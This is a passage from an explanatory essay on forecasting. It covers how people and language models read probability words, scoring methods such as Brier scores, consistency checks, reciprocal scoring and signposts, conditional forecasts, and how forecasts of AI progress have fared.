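| Realistic possibility | 60% | 25–80% |
| Could happen | 40% | 15–60% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 5–30% |

The participants were volunteers, mostly well-educated native English speakers, so interpretations may vary even more among the public. They varied most for "realistic possibility", yet Kucharski points out in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* that British intelligence reports use it as a technical term for a 40–50% chance. Publishing the definitions only partly helps, because people often give such words their own meanings even when they have a glossary.

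A writer can also change the probability readers infer by calling the opposite outcome unlikely instead of calling the outcome likely. On average, the quiz participants took "likely" to mean 73% and "unlikely" to mean 19%. "The bank is likely to cut rates" therefore suggests a 73% chance of a cut, while "the bank is unlikely to leave rates alone" suggests 81%.

Language models interpret these words much as people do. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic asked 19 models to assign probabilities to 11 expressions. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people, though they put "possible" at 51%, compared with 37% for people. But a model may interpret these words as people do and still misuse them in its own answers. *"Very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) lists phrases GPT-4o used when answering science questions, with a mean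 probability of 36% for "very likely" and 71% for "I think".

Friedman and colleagues measured how much accuracy forecasters lose by using words instead of numbers. They took 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, rounded each to the midpoint of the band a phrase would cover, and scored them again. With only two bands, for example, every forecast above 50% became 75%. The table shows how much the Brier score worsened on the median question.

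| Rounded to | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven official phrases, with narrow bands at the ends | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| Seven equal bands | 1.2% | 10.2% |
| Three bands, such as low, medium and high confidence | 7.3% | 54.7% |
| Two bands, as in "we judge that it will" | 22.1% | 141.7% |

Rounding reduced superforecasters' accuracy the most because many of their forecasts were close to 0% or 100%, and right. If an event happens after a 98% forecast, the squared error is 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 75% raises the error to 0.0625.

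Most forecasters lose very little accuracy when their forecasts are expressed in seven well-chosen phrases, so numbers have only a small advantage over a good official scale when everyone knows the scale. The calculation also depends on readers converting each phrase back into exactly the right number, which Kent's colleagues failed to do with a sentence they had approved themselves. The forecasters in Friedman and colleagues' study made their predictions an average of 76 days before the questions closed, so the results don't show whether anyone can usefully distinguish 60% from 65% ten years ahead.

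### From a vague sentence to a question

A probability is useful only if it refers to a clearly defined event. In July 2026, Alexander wanted to know whether a new philanthropic project to end colds and other respiratory infections would succeed. To make the question specific, he asked an AI forecasting system from the company FutureSearch whether the US rate of these infections would halve by 2040. Five minutes later, the system produced a probability of 7% and cited 212 sources.

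Even this question left some doubt about how to tell whether colds had halved. A human superforecaster gave it 5% to 10%, depending on how she read the wording. The halving could refer to all colds, for instance, or only to the number of people who catch at least one in a year. The system's output included the caveat that the United States doesn't routinely count colds across the population, so a real halving might be hard to prove.

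Its rationale also contained a prediction that nobody could score: "compliance with regular nasal sprays or prophylactics is expected to be low". Here is one way to make it scorable.

| What is missing | A version that can be scored |
|---|---|
| What "compliance" means | The share of American adults who used a spray licensed to prevent colds on at least four of the past seven days |
| What "low" means | Under 10% |
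| A date | January 2035 |
| A source | A named national health survey, with the wording of its question agreed now |
| What happens if the question makes no sense | Annul it if no such spray is on sale or the survey doesn't take place |
| Someone to decide | A named person with nothing to gain from either answer |

The system can now give a probability, such as 85%. The rule for annulling matters because, if "no spray on sale" counted as low compliance, the system could do well by predicting that drug companies would fail to bring a spray to market, which is a different forecast.

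The new question is more precise than the old sentence, but it covers less. For example, Americans might ignore the sprays and queue for a vaccine. This gap is wider for broader predictions. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI systems, wanted forecasts of how society would change if AI progress became three times faster. It chose a few measurable stand-ins, including an unprecedented rise or fall in world energy consumption and a higher risk of disasters on the scale of COVID-19. AI could transform society without causing any of them, so a "no" on energy would be only weak evidence that little had changed. Asking several such questions helps, provided they don't all depend on the same measurement.

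### "I was almost right"

Clear questions also make it harder to explain a failure away. When Tetlock went back to experts whose forecasts had failed, many of them defended their reasoning. The investment research firm CXO Advisory lists three of the defences in his book: the timing was off, the forecast was almost right, and the expert was unlucky. Some experts who had predicted in 1988 that the Soviet Communist Party would become more authoritarian later pointed out that the hardliners' coup of 1991 had nearly succeeded. Others who had expected white minority rule in South Africa to continue said that it might have continued without F. W. de Klerk and Nelson Mandela.

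Such excuses can be true, since the coup might really have succeeded and a good forecaster will sometimes be unlucky. But experts used them more when they had been more confident. Those who defended a failed forecast strongly also tended to stay as confident as before, while those who did not became less sure. People also want credit for being nearly right, but seldom ask for a lower score when their successful forecasts nearly failed.

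A record made in advance can settle most of these arguments.

| Excuse | What to write down beforehand |
|---|---|
| "I was just off on timing" | A deadline, and probabilities for some later dates |
| "I was almost right" | A separate probability for the near miss |
| "It was bad luck" | The probability, kept with all the forecaster's others |
| "The conditions weren't met" | The exact conditions, and who decides whether they were met |

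Suppose a forecaster gives a 65% chance of an interest-rate cut by June and 85% by December, and the central bank cuts in September. The forecaster gets credit for expecting a cut by December but loses some for expecting one by June. Someone who wrote only that a cut was "a matter of timing" can claim full credit whenever it comes. Similarly, an expert who thought a Soviet coup likely could have given separate probabilities for an attempted coup and a successful one.

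The record should carry a date that the forecaster can't alter, and the criteria for resolving the question must stay fixed once forecasting begins. The person who resolves the question should have no stake in it. Alexander complains that traders on prediction markets exploit criteria that don't match a question's plain meaning, and that some have threatened journalists to keep inconvenient information out of the news.

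Such records are just as necessary for AI systems. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, writes that experts and language models "share a talent for plausible self-justification". A model asked to explain last year's failed forecast may not be the version that made it. It will still write a fluent explanation, but only the saved forecast and notes can show what the original system relied on.

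### Probabilities that can't all be true

A recorded forecast can be scored once its outcome is known. A *consistency check*, in which an evaluator asks for several related probabilities and tests whether they contradict each other, can reveal some errors immediately.

Suppose an AI forecasting system gives a 60% chance that the central bank will cut its rate by June, a 70% chance that inflation will be below 3% in June, and a 15% chance of both. Each number looks reasonable alone. But if the bank cuts in 60 of 100 possible futures and inflation is low in 70, the two groups must overlap in at least 30:

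Chance of both ≥ 60% + 70% − 100% = 30%

We can tell before June that at least one of the numbers is wrong. One way to fix this is to spread the correction equally across the three numbers, which changes them to 55%, 65% and 20%. The table shows the total squared error on the three questions for each possible outcome.

| What happens | Original forecasts | Repaired forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Cut and low inflation | 0.973 | 0.965 |
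| Cut only | 0.673 | 0.665 |
| Low inflation only | 0.473 | 0.465 |
| Neither | 0.873 | 0.765 |

The repaired forecasts score better whatever happens. Any set of probabilities that can't all hold can be improved this way, so an inconsistent forecaster scores worse than necessary. In most rows, though, the improvement is tiny, and the repair doesn't show which of the three numbers was wrong.

Some evidence links consistency to accuracy. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) found that models that gave fewer contradictory answers also tended to have better Brier scores.

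The link may weaken as systems improve. De Neufville writes that AI forecasting agents now account for the fact that probabilities add up to 100%, and a developer can easily write a program that adjusts the answers until they do. A harder test would put the related questions in separate sessions, so that the system has no access to its earlier answers. It should also repeat each question, because a forecast can move by several points between runs for no particular reason.

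Failing a consistency test is much more informative than passing one. Passing proves little, because a forecaster who knows only base rates, or who is wrong about everything, can still be perfectly consistent.

### Scoring against other forecasters

*Reciprocal scoring* scores a forecast against other people's forecasts instead of the outcome. The organisers put skilled forecasters into two groups that can't communicate, and reward each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. The other group is presumably looking for the truth, so a participant's best approach should be to study the question carefully and expect the others to reach a similar answer.

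Karger, Monrad, Mellers and Tetlock proposed the method in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). On questions they could check, it produced forecasts about as accurate as those produced by ordinary scoring. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used it for forecasts about events too distant to check.

Alexander informally made this kind of comparison for the question about colds. A second AI system, from Preseen, gave 8.8%, close to FutureSearch's 7% and the superforecaster's 5% to 10%. This agreement makes it less likely that the 7% came from a misread page or some other mistake by one system. But the systems probably read many of the same pages, so they could easily share an error.

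Alexander didn't accept the two systems' similar forecasts on a question that mattered more to him. He asked both for the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch gave 1% and Preseen 2.2%. He suspected that the question was too different from those on which such systems have been shown to forecast well. He may be right, but people also tend to raise this objection to forecasts they dislike.

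The method's main weakness is its treatment of anyone who knows better. A forecaster with good reasons for an unusual view loses points by reporting it, unless the other group is likely to find the same reasons. So reciprocal scoring works best where the forecasters already have a good record on similar questions, and worst where they all share a blind spot. (Blind review of rationales has a different weakness, since even experienced reviewers reward length.)

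### Signposts

A distant forecast can also imply something about the next few years. We can then score a prediction about a nearer event, called a *signpost*, and use the result to update the distant forecast.

The forecaster gives a 7% chance that colds will halve by 2040. Suppose they also think a broad cold vaccine is 80% likely to enter a late-stage trial by 2031 if colds are going to halve, and 20% likely if they aren't.

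Chance of a trial by 2031 = 0.07 × 0.8 + 0.93 × 0.2 = 24%

Chance of halving if there is a trial = 0.056 / 0.242 = 23%

Chance of halving if there is no trial = 0.014 / 0.758 = 2%

The 24% can be scored in 2031. The other two figures commit the forecaster in advance to changing their mind, which makes it harder to say afterwards that the trial never mattered. A good signpost is one that people with rival views disagree about. If optimists and pessimists both give the trial a 24% chance, its result can't help anyone choose between their views.

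Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, describes learning from something like signposts. In early 2025, his forecasts of AI progress fell about halfway between a slow trend and a faster one. By the end of the year, test results clearly showed that progress was following the faster trend, and his forecasts became more accurate. This is one person's account of his own record, so it illustrates how signposts can help more than it tests whether they do.

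The score for a signpost also doesn't test its connection with the distant event, so the forecaster's 24% may prove excellent while the 80% and 20% behind it are badly wrong. Skill at forecasting signposts may not carry over to distant events either. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) suggests that people who practise on short questions learn that things usually change more slowly than expected, which could mislead them about events many years away.

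### If this, then that

Conditional forecasts appeal to decision-makers because they seem to show what a policy would do. But forecasters can also use them to avoid committing to an estimate. Kent admitted that when his colleagues had to estimate something they couldn't, they sometimes wrote that a situation would probably continue "but only if" certain conditions held, then discussed those conditions without saying how likely any of them was.

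A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition is met. If a system makes 100 forecasts, each conditional on the adoption of a policy that has a 10% chance of being adopted, about ten can be scored on average. Organisers can score more forecasts by choosing policies that are more likely to be adopted, but those may not be the policies people most want to know about.

AI systems have also done worse at conditional forecasts than at ordinary ones. In November 2026, Alexander reported that the Forecasting Research Institute had found a significant gap in tests about a year earlier and was preparing a new test. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought that AI was still behind the best superforecasters. Good scores on ForecastBench are therefore weak evidence for an AI system's claims about what a policy would achieve.

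Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show whether one event would cause another. Alexander gives the example of whether a Democratic victory would harm the economy. The invented figures below cover 100 possible futures. In them, voters tend to elect Democrats when the economy is already weak, and a weak economy is more likely to go into recession whoever wins.

| Economy before the election | Democrats win | Recession follows | Republicans win | Recession follows |
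|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 40 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Strong | 10 | 1 | 40 | 4 |
| Total | 50 | 21 (42%) | 50 | 9 (18%) |

In this example, "If the Democrats win, there is a 42% chance of a recession" is a perfectly calibrated forecast. But it is a bad reason to vote Republican, because the winner makes no difference to the chance of a recession in either row. A rationale could make the 42% sound like the effect of Democratic policies, and no outcome would reveal the mistake.

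Splitting the futures by the state of the economy solves the problem in this table. Real elections involve many such factors, and ten factors with two values each make 1,024 combinations. No human team would forecast them all, but an AI system could do so with fairly little compute. At least one company is trying something similar, although Alexander knows of no studies of how well it works. The method can fail if the system omits an important factor.

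The Institute's researchers hope to learn more from Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens, which they cannot do with a real country. This can show whether a system distinguishes causes from coincidences. It is harder to establish whether that skill carries over from a game with fixed rules to real economies.

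### Forecasts of AI progress

Many forecasts about AI itself have already resolved, and they were mostly too cautious. The superforecasters and experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament underestimated AI, and according to Alexander's November account, leading human and AI forecasters have kept doing so every year. The table gives examples from Alexander and Todd.

| Forecast | What happened |
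|---|---|
| AI has a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem in 2026 (leading human and AI forecasters, summer 2026) | AI solved one in September 2026 |
| AI will score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026 (Todd, August 2025) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| AI will usually manage software tasks that take people three hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | AI reached this level in April 2026 |
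| OpenAI and Anthropic will have yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The Millennium Problems are seven famous questions in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. Professional researchers had predicted an even later date. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median answer was that AI wouldn't solve a problem of this kind until about 2054.

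One miss on a 5% forecast proves little, and the other misses aren't fully independent evidence, because they all resulted from the same unexpectedly fast trend. Some experts told Alexander they saw no problem at all. But forecasters had several years to notice that they kept missing in the same direction. Being used to short-term forecasting doesn't excuse them much, because the Millennium forecast covered only a few months.

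Reciprocal scoring, which grades a forecast by its distance from other forecasters' median, would have made matters worse. Suppose someone had given AI a 40% chance of solving a Millennium Problem in 2026, when the median was 5%. Their squared difference from the median would have been 0.12, much worse than the 0 for someone who copied the 5%. Once AI had solved one, the first forecaster's Brier score would have been 0.36 and the copier's 0.90, where lower is better.

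A different selection of forecasts seems to show the opposite error. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the website AI Forecast Ledger, tracks what it calls "the loudest public predictions about AI". By September 2026, it had settled five and counted four as misses, including one that AI would make radiologists obsolete and another that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. All five were predictions that AI would achieve something, so any miss had to come from expecting too much. Todd looked at typical forecasters as well as loud ones. He found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and that someone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to take between six and 18 months would have done well.

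Forecasters' record of underestimating AI's test scores is a reason to raise forecasts of test scores, but not necessarily forecasts of employment. Most forecasters were right that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on economic growth or employment, so raising every forecast about AI would be a mistake.

The 5% forecast also shows that a confident forecast can sound cautious. Giving AI a 5% chance of solving a famous problem means giving it a 95% chance of failing, which is as strong a claim as a 95% chance of success. Sceptics can also use confident wording. Todd recalls that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's progress in mathematics, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

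A more cautious writer might have said in the summer of 2026 that AI "may eventually contribute to a Millennium Problem, though serious obstacles remain". That sentence is as consistent with a 5% chance as with a 60% chance, and it would have looked sensible whatever happened in September. The 5% forecast deserves more credit because it was clear enough to turn out wrong.
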